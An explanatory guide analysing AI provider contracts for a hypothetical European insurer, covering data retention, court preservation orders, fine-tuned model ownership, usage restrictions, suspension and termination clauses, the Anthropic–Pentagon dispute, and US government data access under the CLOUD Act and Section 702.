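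AWS has since changed its arrangement. Its current documentation, *Data retention*, describes an "aws_review" mode, under which AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days and its own staff carry out any human review. AWS does not share the content with Anthropic "today". The old "provider_data_share" mode still works but now has the same effect. A customer that selected it in June should switch, because the old setting still records consent to sharing, which AWS might resume. Customers that let AWS process requests in several regions should also check where the logs are stored, since AWS keeps them in the region that handled the request.

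Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention until the new safeguards are ready. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, after which AWS will again keep all traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement earlier.

The insurer can split its work between two workspaces on Anthropic's own platform. It can allow storage in one and use a Fable model there for software development, while sending medical reports to an older Claude model from another that still has zero data retention. This works as long as the older model remains available and Anthropic does not add it to the list.

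### The preservation order in The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later argued that OpenAI was deleting conversations that could serve as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

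The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It therefore affected consumers and also business customers on the ordinary API terms, who had no part in the lawsuit. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

The judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, so its customers depended on a decision that the judge could have made differently. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve.

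District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

If the insurer had been an ordinary API customer sending 10,000 prompts a day, OpenAI would normally have held about 300,000 exchanges at any time. The 136-day order would have added 1.36 million, bringing the total to about 1.66 million. The insurer would have had no claim for breach of contract, because OpenAI's deletion promise excludes data it is legally required to keep.

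A court can also order a provider to give stored logs to the opposing party in a lawsuit. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, Judge Stein upheld an order in January 2026 requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Governments can demand stored content too, including under the CLOUD Act, although it may be unreadable if the customer holds the encryption keys.

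A promise not to store data protects a customer better than a promise to delete it, because a court can order the provider to stop deleting before the data is gone. Even a promise not to store data does not protect the customer completely. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve server data that existed only briefly in its computers' memory. A court could try something similar with an AI provider, but it would have to order the company to start creating records, which is more intrusive and easier to oppose.

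### Who controls a fine-tuned model

The insurer owns the claims decisions it used to fine-tune its model but does not own the model, although its managers may assume it does. Anthropic's terms treat fine-tuning data as customer content and permit training on it solely for the customer's use of the fine-tuning service, which protects the insurer against a competitor using the model. But they do not transfer the trained model to the customer, and the Commercial Terms exclude any implied transfer of intellectual property. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement likewise gives the customer only a limited right to use the services.

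The provider also decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Since 7 May 2026, it has refused training jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning, and since 2 July from those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. The customer can therefore use its model for a while but will be unable to update it there when its claims rules change.

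Microsoft's customers have more time to train some of the same models, but Microsoft has set a retirement date of 31 March 2027 for fine-tuned deployments of one version of GPT-4o. If the insurer had signed a three-year contract in March 2026 and built its claims tool on that version, it would lose the model with two years and €2.4 million of its commitment left. It could spend that money on other models, but it would have to pay for retraining and testing.

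Deletion is uncertain as well. A fine-tuned model can memorise parts of its training examples, but a clause requiring the provider to delete "all copies" of customer data may not cover the model. OpenAI keeps data from fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes it, and zero data retention does not cover those jobs. The insurer should keep its own copy of the training set and test cases to reuse with another model. To control the model itself, it would have to fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the resulting file, which also affects the cost of moving.

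### What to ask for

The insurer should ask exactly which products, models and accounts a retention promise covers, and which features it excludes. It should also ask who can read flagged content, where the logs are, how long the provider keeps flagged exchanges, and whether usage records follow the same rules. The order form should include the answers. Providers have granted some of the clauses below, at least to certain customers.

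| Clause to request | Evidence that providers grant it |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for named models and accounts | Anthropic and OpenAI grant it by approval |
| Monitoring logs in the customer's own cloud account, under its own keys | Anthropic is introducing this in phases; OpenAI offers customer-controlled storage to approved customers |
| Alerts go to the customer, with no routine human review by the provider | Part of Anthropic's new safeguards |
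| A log of each time the provider's staff read the customer's content | Anthropic offers this to eligible organisations |
| Data processing terms fixed at the date of the order | Anthropic grants this to US federal buyers |
| No withdrawal of zero data retention during the contract | No known public example; Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the power |
| Deletion of the fine-tuned model along with its training data | No known public example |

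The insurer can also check the provider's compliance. Anthropic allows a customer to audit its data protection controls at the customer's expense, normally no more than once every 12 months, and will supply reports from its outside auditors. OpenAI also limits audits to one a year and may provide a summary of its audit reports where the law permits. A mid-sized customer will usually rely on the reports, so it should ask whether the auditors tested that customer content is deleted or only checked that a deletion policy exists.

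A provider is unlikely to give up its power to withdraw zero data retention, because it cannot know what its next model will be able to do. The insurer is more likely to succeed if it asks for its proposed termination right to cover this case explicitly. The clause could require 90 days' written notice before the provider starts storing content from a model already in use, and let the insurer terminate if no equivalent model is available under the old terms.

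## What customers are forbidden to do, and when the provider may cut them off

The insurer can lose access to the model even after it has settled who may read its claims files. Providers restrict what customers may do with their models and which companies may use them, and they reserve the right to stop the service if a customer violates those restrictions. Anthropic can also stop it for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as a rise in its own costs.

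### Forbidden uses

Usage policies typically ban weapons development, malware, fraud and child abuse material. An ordinary insurer will not do any of this, but it could easily break the rules on sensitive decisions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in insurance, among other fields, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required insurers using Claude for consumer-facing claims decisions to have a qualified professional check its output first and to disclose that they were using AI. An insurer that cleared a backlog by letting its claims tool reject small claims automatically could break both policies.

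Product terms add narrower limits. OpenAI's Service Terms forbid customers from using its image features to identify people or infer private or sensitive information about them. A claims handler who uploads a photograph of an injured policyholder and asks how serious the injury looks may be in breach. OpenAI also disclaims any use of its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

Anthropic holds a customer responsible for all activity under its account, including its employees' conduct. The customer must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from a breach of the usage policy, and the liability cap does not limit that duty. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar arrangement. Both companies give the customer an uncapped promise in return, but only for intellectual property claims.

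### Bans on building competing models

Model developers worry about distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers and so copies part of its ability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

The contractual bans go well beyond such cases. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build any competing product or service, to resell them without approval, or to help anyone else do either. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a narrower ban, on using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers may still use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute those models or sell access to them.

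Suppose the insurer wants to train an open-weight model on two years of summaries that a rented model wrote, so that it can eventually stop renting. OpenAI's exception would cover a model that sorts claims by type, but probably not one that writes summaries. The insurer could argue that an in-house tool it never sells doesn't compete with anyone, but Anthropic could reply that the tool replaces Claude. The insurer would be safer training on summaries its own staff wrote, or getting written permission before the provider has any reason to refuse.

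Anthropic's ban matters more to software companies because Anthropic keeps adding products, and each one creates new competitors. An insurer that buys its claims tool from a reseller could lose the tool because of a dispute between the reseller and Anthropic.

### Regions, owners and identity checks

Both companies publish lists of supported countries. OpenAI's customers and their end users may not use the service anywhere else, and a violation can lead to suspension. An employee on a business trip or a contractor abroad could break this rule by logging in, so the insurer should block logins from unsupported countries.

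Anthropic also restricts customers based on who owns them. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic argued that such companies can come under legal pressure from their home governments to share data or assist the security services, and that they could use subsidiaries abroad to get around its regional limits.

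The rule can exclude long-established European companies. In 2025 the Shanghai-based group Fosun owned about 85% of Fidelidade, Portugal's largest insurer, so the rule would seem to exclude Fidelidade. The insurer in the example could comply for two years and then lose access to Claude because a Chinese investor bought 51% of its shares.

Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organisations to have a person submit a government identity document before using its most advanced models. The insurer should choose in advance who will answer these requests, since ignoring one could be grounds for suspension.

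### How suspension differs from termination

The contract stays in force during a suspension, so the customer normally still has to pay. Termination for breach ends the contract because one side broke it and, usually, did not fix the breach in time. Termination for convenience requires no reason.

Anthropic has the widest power to suspend. It may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk, that the customer or any single user is breaking the law or its rules, or that the law forbids it to serve the customer. It may also suspend if serving the customer would materially increase its costs or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, neither of which the insurer could prevent.

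OpenAI's grounds for suspension are narrower. The May 2025 agreement lets it suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or policies, or if it needs to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". It can also suspend for overdue fees. The agreement in force since 1 January 2026 keeps the three main grounds, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas. These grounds still leave OpenAI considerable discretion, because the 2025 definition of a Security Emergency includes any use that could reasonably result in liability to OpenAI.

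The table compares Anthropic's current terms with two versions of OpenAI's agreement, the public text of May 2025 and the text the US General Services Administration (GSA) approved in April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | OpenAI, US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for suspected breach | On reasonable belief | If the customer violates the agreement or policies | Subject to the government's disputes procedure |
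| Suspension without customer fault | Legal bar, higher costs, supplier cut-off, risk to the service | Legal requirement | Legal requirement |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, not necessarily in advance | Reasonable efforts in advance, unless urgent | Reasonable efforts in advance, unless urgent |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days without a fix | After 30 days without a fix | Subject to the disputes procedure |
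| Termination for convenience | By Anthropic on 30 days' notice, by the customer at any time | No general right | No general right for OpenAI |
| Liability for a permitted suspension | Expressly excluded | No specific exclusion | No specific exclusion |

If one employee breaks OpenAI's rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account and act itself only if the customer doesn't. Anthropic's terms don't include this step, so one employee's misuse could justify cutting off the whole company, although Anthropic can choose to suspend only part of the service.

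OpenAI's product terms weaken this protection. OpenAI can remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, at any time without notice, and it can give written notice to end the licence for software installed on the customer's own machines. If the insurer's staff built their claims process around a GPT, the suspension clause in the main agreement might not help them.

Termination for convenience is the biggest difference for a customer with a long contract. Unless its order form provides otherwise, the insurer must spend €3.6 million with Anthropic over three years, but Anthropic can stop serving it on 30 days' notice. AWS's Customer Agreement has long let AWS terminate on 30 days' notice too, so buying through Bedrock does not necessarily solve the problem.

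OpenAI's customers have more certainty about the service but face a harsher payment rule. Under the May 2025 text, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due as soon as the agreement ends, unless the customer terminated for cause. If OpenAI ended the contract after one year because the insurer had failed to correct a breach, the insurer would owe €2.4 million immediately. The rule could apply even if the insurer had done nothing wrong, because OpenAI may also terminate if it cannot resolve an infringement claim against its service. In that case OpenAI must refund prepaid fees, but the agreement does not cancel the rest of the commitment.

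Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not cover minimum commitments, so the order form has to specify whether the insurer still owes €2.4 million if Anthropic ends the contract.

### What ten days without the service would cost the insurer

Suppose Anthropic suspends the insurer after its first year because automated systems have flagged a series of arson claims. The insurer appeals and gets its access back ten days later. Each day without access costs it €25,000 for temporary claims staff, €15,000 for a replacement AI service and €20,000 in lost new business, for a total of €600,000 over the ten days.

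Anthropic caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, here €1.2 million, so the whole loss appears to fit under the cap. But Anthropic accepts no liability for any consequence of a suspension on one of its listed grounds. If it reasonably believed that the insurer was breaking the rules, the insurer recovers nothing, even though the belief was wrong.

The insurer's best argument is that Anthropic had no reasonable basis for its belief. The exclusion covers only suspensions on the listed grounds, so an unjustified suspension would be an ordinary breach of contract. Even then, Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits and the cost of buying substitute services. OpenAI excludes lost profits but does not mention substitute services, so the insurer could more easily argue that their cost is a direct loss.

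| Loss over ten days | Amount | Anthropic, listed ground | Anthropic, no valid ground | OpenAI, no valid ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary staff | €250,000 | None | Possibly recoverable | Possibly recoverable |
| Replacement AI service | €150,000 | None | Excluded | Possibly recoverable |
| Lost new business | €200,000 | None | Excluded | Excluded |
| Most the insurer could recover | | €0 | €250,000 | €400,000 |

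These are upper limits. Anthropic could argue that temporary staff are also a substitute service, which would reduce the middle figure to zero. The cap also depends on the fees already paid, which three months into the contract would be about €300,000, half the insurer's loss. A justified suspension by OpenAI would also leave the insurer with nothing, since OpenAI would not have broken the contract.

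The minimum commitment continues to apply during the suspension. Ten days of it comes to about €33,000 of the €1.2 million annual sum, and neither company's standard suspension clause entitles the customer to get that back.

Arbitration would be too slow to restore the service because of the 45-day settlement period. But Anthropic's terms let either side seek equitable relief, so the insurer could ask an Irish court for an injunction ordering Anthropic to keep the service running. Courts usually refuse injunctions when money would be an adequate remedy. In *AB v CD* (2014), a dispute over the termination of a software licence, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a clause restricting damages can count in favour of an injunction. An Irish court need not follow that decision but may find it persuasive. The insurer would still need strong evidence that Anthropic had no right to suspend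 the service.

### How providers have used these powers

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had published a review in May that found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. After the new report it investigated again, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

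Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. This should reassure customers who care about confidentiality, but it also explains why Microsoft had missed the problem. Microsoft enforced its rule only after journalists had found sources inside the project. Its response was narrow, and it continued to provide other services to the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to transfer it to AWS, so the customer lost a supplier and was delayed.

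Providers have acted faster when competition was involved. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf said it had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through, but Windsurf's customers had lost a feature because of a deal they had no part in.

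Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude that August, saying OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool in breach of the terms. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard industry practice. Anthropic agreed to keep allowing OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

These cases are too few to show how often providers cut off ordinary customers, whose disputes journalists rarely cover. They do show that notice can be very short and that a commercial conflict can be enough for a provider to cut a customer off.

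### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In the most important dispute over a usage policy so far, the customer punished the provider. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

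Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, so some companies lost a tool because of a dispute between the department and Anthropic.

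In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. Anthropic answered that it had no access that would let it do so once the model was running on the military's systems. For any buyer, this risk depends on who operates the model. A provider that runs inference on its own servers can stop the service at will, while one that has installed the model on the customer's isolated machines may have only a contractual claim.

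Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used separate legal powers, and the results conflict. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

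On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The two rulings concern different statutes, so the government can lose in California and still keep Claude out of the Pentagon.

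On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary nearly unlimited power over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. His evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, which is suggestive but a small sample.

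The demand for unrestricted use has also spread to civilian purchasing. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and barred the systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. After public comments, the GSA revised the clause, including some changes that industry groups had requested, and set 19 October as its start date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The final licence wording determines how much of a supplier's usage policy survives, so companies that sell to US agencies should compare it with the March draft.

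The government has not entirely stopped buying Claude. Eight days after the clause's start date, the GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer federal agencies a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase, Wilkinson reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

### Whether providers should have these powers

Providers have a good case for having the power to cut off some customers quickly. A stolen account can send thousands of malicious requests in an hour, and the provider may be the only party that sees them. Sanctions and export controls can make it a crime to keep serving someone, so no provider can promise to continue service regardless of the law. Unit 8200's use of Azure also suggests that a company's rules can sometimes restrain a customer when no court has done so.

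Amodei also said that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about where a product fails. Anthropic had put its limits in the contract before the dispute began, so the Pentagon knew what it was buying.

Critics object that a private company should not decide which lawful activities may go ahead. Legislatures debate laws in public and courts interpret them, but a provider can quickly rewrite its usage policy and then judge for itself whether a customer has broken it. The Pentagon argued that the law already restricts surveillance and weapons, and that a contractor should not add its own veto. Providers also have commercial interests. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf protected its position against a rival, even if there are safety arguments for other parts of its terms.

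The objection is strongest where customers have few alternatives. If a dozen companies sell equivalent models, a customer refused by one has to migrate to another. If only two or three do and their policies are similar, their refusals work almost like a legal ban. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, which makes its blacklist hard to justify as a response to a supplier's veto. An insurer with a fine-tuned model and 40 terabytes of stored documents may find it much harder to switch in a month.

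The arguments for emergency powers do not support every power in the contracts. Preventing misuse can justify suspending an account before a full investigation, but not refusing compensation after a careless mistake. Nor does it justify cutting off service on cost grounds, since Anthropic can already raise its published prices on 30 days' notice. A customer can accept that the provider must be able to act before investigating fully and still insist on a prompt review and a fair split of the losses.

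### Clauses that limit the power

The US government's version of OpenAI's agreement is a useful precedent. It removes breach as a ground for suspension in the main suspension clause and limits any suspension to as long as reasonably necessary. OpenAI must keep performing while a dispute is pending. The agreement also drops the rule that made the unpaid commitment due on termination, and it gives the customer a proportionate refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has bought.

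An insurer has less leverage, but it could ask for the following:

- **Approved uses.** The order form describes the claims tool, including the violent and medical content it handles and the human review of decisions, and the provider confirms that this use complies with its policies.
- **Limited scope.** The provider suspends only the user, account or feature that caused the problem, and suspends everything only if a narrower step would not work.
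- **Notice and review.** The provider gives five business days' written notice with reasons, except in an emergency or where the law forbids it. A named person reviews any emergency suspension within 24 hours.
- **No suspension for cost.** If serving the customer becomes more expensive, the provider must propose a new price, and the customer may leave without paying the remaining commitment.
- **Compensation.** The minimum commitment falls for each day of suspension. If the customer did not cause the suspension, the provider pays its documented costs, including temporary staff and a replacement service, up to the ordinary cap.
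- **A fixed term.** The provider gives up termination for convenience for three years, or gives 180 days' notice and cancels the remaining commitment.
- **Changes of ownership.** If a new shareholder makes the customer ineligible, the provider continues the service for 180 days unless the law forbids it.
- **Access to data.** The customer can download its stored documents during a suspension as well as after termination.

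The provider is likely to accept the clauses on scope and approved uses because they are small concessions. It will resist compensation, because one mistaken rule in an automated system could suspend hundreds of customers at once. One compromise is to cap compensation for suspensions at three months' fees, which is €300,000 for the insurer. That would cover half of the ten-day loss and give the provider a financial reason to answer an appeal quickly.

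None of these clauses can keep the service running if a government orders the provider to stop. Any compensation under them would also reach the insurer only after the service had stopped, so the insurer needs a second model already tested on its own claims.

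## Government orders to hand over customer data

The insurer's contract with its provider does not bind a government that wants to read the insurer's claims files. A provider must obey a disclosure order whatever it has promised its customer, and a court can punish a refusal. American law gets most of the attention because most of the large AI providers are American. American criminal investigators and intelligence agencies use different powers, and a European customer has much better protection against the investigators.

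### How a US warrant reaches a file in Frankfurt

Suppose the FBI is investigating an arson ring, and one suspect has a policy with the insurer. The insurer stores the suspect's claim in an American cloud host's data centre in Frankfurt.

The investigators need a provider within US jurisdiction, which includes any company headquartered in the US. For a foreign company, courts look at how far it has directed its business at the US, according to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). The provider must also fall under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. An AI service that processes customers' text seems to fit that wording, although Congress wrote it decades before such services existed.

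To get the content of the file, the investigators apply to a judge for a warrant. They must swear to facts that show probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must describe what they may take, so it should not authorise a search of every claim the insurer holds. They often need only a subpoena to get account records, such as names, addresses and bank details.

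The warrant requirement is less secure than the department suggests. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the 1986 text still allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for content more than 180 days old, and for content that a remote computing service holds. An AI provider may well be such a service. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and investigators have generally sought warrants for content since then. But a foreign company may not be able to claim that constitutional right for data abroad, so the insurer is relying partly on the department's practice.

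Storing a file in Frankfurt does not defeat a US warrant for it. Under the US *CLOUD Act*, passed in March 2018, a provider must disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act overturned the result of a 2016 appeals court ruling that Microsoft did not have to hand over data it stored in Ireland, which was sought in a drugs case. The Justice Department maintains that the Act only restored the usual understanding of the law.

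The FBI serves the warrant on the cloud host, not the insurer. The host's staff can retrieve the file from Frankfurt without involving anyone in Germany, and a judge can temporarily forbid the host from telling the insurer.

### How a provider can object

A provider can argue that a warrant is too broad or too vague, or that the court has no authority over the company. The CLOUD Act adds a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but its conditions are narrow. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the US, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A qualifying government has a data-access agreement with the US and gives providers similar rights to object. The provider has 14 days to file a challenge, and it normally does not have to produce the data while the court decides.

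The court then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, the customer's connection to the US, the data's importance to the investigation, and whether investigators could get the data in a less harmful way. Lawyers call this a comity analysis.

The UK has had an agreement with the US since October 2022, but the EU had none in early 2026, so a provider could not use this procedure to defend the insurer. *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* (2026), by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, lists the procedure among the safeguards for Swiss public bodies but does not mention that it requires an agreement, which makes the safeguard look broader than it is.

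The Act expressly preserves the comity rules that judges developed before it, so a provider can still ask a court to apply them. CMS is not aware of any cloud provider that has had to test them. Prosecutors may also back down. They need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs to seek data held abroad, and they can narrow the request or ask the other country's authorities for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Treaty requests can take many months, which is the main reason investigators prefer to go to the provider.

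### Intelligence orders under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask a special court to approve rules for choosing targets and handling the communications collected. The court can approve the rules for up to a year. With that approval, the government can direct providers to assist.

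The agencies need only be seeking foreign intelligence, which can include information about another country's foreign policy. They do not have to show that a target has committed a crime or works for a foreign state. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), they collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. An insurer is an unlikely target, but one of its policyholders might be a diplomat or an arms dealer. The provider can challenge a directive before the special court, but the insurer would normally never learn of the directive.

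Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on its renewal. Existing orders remain in force until they expire, and the court had approved the programme for another year in March 2026. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), EPIC, a privacy organisation that opposes the programme, also treats the idea that surveillance stopped in June as a myth.

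A provider that refused a directive because of the lapse would probably lose in court. The court can still hold it in contempt, and in 2008 the same court enforced directives under similar transition rules after an earlier surveillance law expired. A provider that complies is still protected from customers' lawsuits.

If Congress does not renew Section 702, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target after March, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a real improvement for European customers. But in November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, including a warrant requirement. The leading proposal would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans, which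 would not protect Europeans. The insurer's contract runs for three years, so it should assume, when planning, that Section 702 or a similar law will return.

### Whether a European subsidiary is out of reach

Many European customers sign with a provider's local subsidiary, and providers sometimes present this as protection from US orders. Whether it works depends on the meaning of "control" in the CLOUD Act's phrase "possession, custody, or control", which the Act does not define. US courts have applied the same phrase in civil lawsuits for decades. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, and others ask whether it could get them in practice. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) warned that investigators willing to take risks could read the phrase aggressively.

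Critics think a provider's ownership determines whether US law applies. In Computer Weekly's *Why legal control beats location in data sovereignty*, Jake Madders argues that a London data centre does not protect a "sovereign" cloud from US law if the parent company is American. The parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors and replace them if they refuse an instruction, and it usually writes the software. Madders co-founded a British hosting company that competes with the American hosts, so he has an interest in the argument. But CMS, which considers the practical risk low, agrees that a local company with a US parent remains subject to the Act.

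Providers reply that owning a company is different from controlling its customers' data. If only the subsidiary's employees can log in, and European law forbids them to send data to the parent, then the parent cannot carry out an order to hand it over. This argument is serious because a shareholder does not automatically have a right to see the records of a subsidiary's customers. The argument fails if the parent's engineers can log in to fix problems, or if the subsidiary installs the parent's updates without checking them, because the parent could then obtain the data. No court appears to have decided the point for a cloud provider under the CLOUD Act.

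A buyer should ask who can log in and who approves updates, because the name on the contract is much weaker evidence of who controls the service. For example, Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish company, but the standard terms do not guarantee that only the Irish company runs the servers.

European ownership doesn't remove the risk completely, because a European company with American operations can also receive an order. CMS thinks having American customers is enough, and it cites a paper from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre suggesting that employing US nationals with access to the data might be enough too. The Justice Department is more cautious, saying that a company must have sufficient contacts with the US and that a court decides this on the facts.

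### What Microsoft told the French parliament, and how often disclosure happens

Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath on 10 June 2025 before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's permission, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. The questions concerned data from UGAP, which buys for schools, town halls and other public bodies, heise online's *Not sovereign* reported. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

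Carniaux was describing the law, and any American provider would have had to give the same answer. His testimony does not show that Microsoft had handed over any French data. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified under oath at a later inquiry that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, hearing of 13 May 2026).

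De Bilbao also told the deputies that Microsoft's contracts with European customers commit it to respecting EU law without exception. That is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's answer. If a US court upheld an order that EU law forbade Microsoft to obey, the company would have to break either US or EU law, and Carniaux had already indicated that it would obey the US order.

The available figures support the lawyers who consider such cases rare. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for enterprise cloud customers' data. It gave US authorities content from five non-US enterprise customers whose data was outside the US, none of them in the EU. The number was also five in the first half of 2025, and one of those customers was an EU company working as a US government contractor. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has never given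 the US government content that an AWS enterprise or government customer stored outside the US.

Bär & Karrer put Microsoft's disclosures of foreign enterprise content, which affected five customers, at 0.008% of all requests since the CLOUD Act took effect. This understates the risk, because more than 99% of the requests concern consumers. Compared with the 173 enterprise requests, the five customers come to about 3%, though five is still very few for a company with so many business customers.

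These figures are inconclusive about future risk. They cover law enforcement orders but not intelligence orders, whose numbers US rules let companies publish only in broad ranges. They also come mostly from years when providers held far fewer AI prompts. CMS attributes the low numbers partly to the US government's choice to avoid European companies' data, which another administration could reverse.

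An insurer's files interest investigators more than most office documents do, because they contain evidence of arson and fraud. But the insurer is more likely to lose those files to hackers than to a US warrant, so it would be a mistake to move them to a less secure provider only to escape the CLOUD Act. A ministry with diplomatic files could reasonably decide differently, since a single disclosure might do lasting damage.

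### Orders from other countries

The Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as ordinary by international standards. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties, requires its members to be able to order companies in their territory to produce data the companies control, and makes no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists France, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim this power. The UK passed its own law on overseas production orders in 2019.

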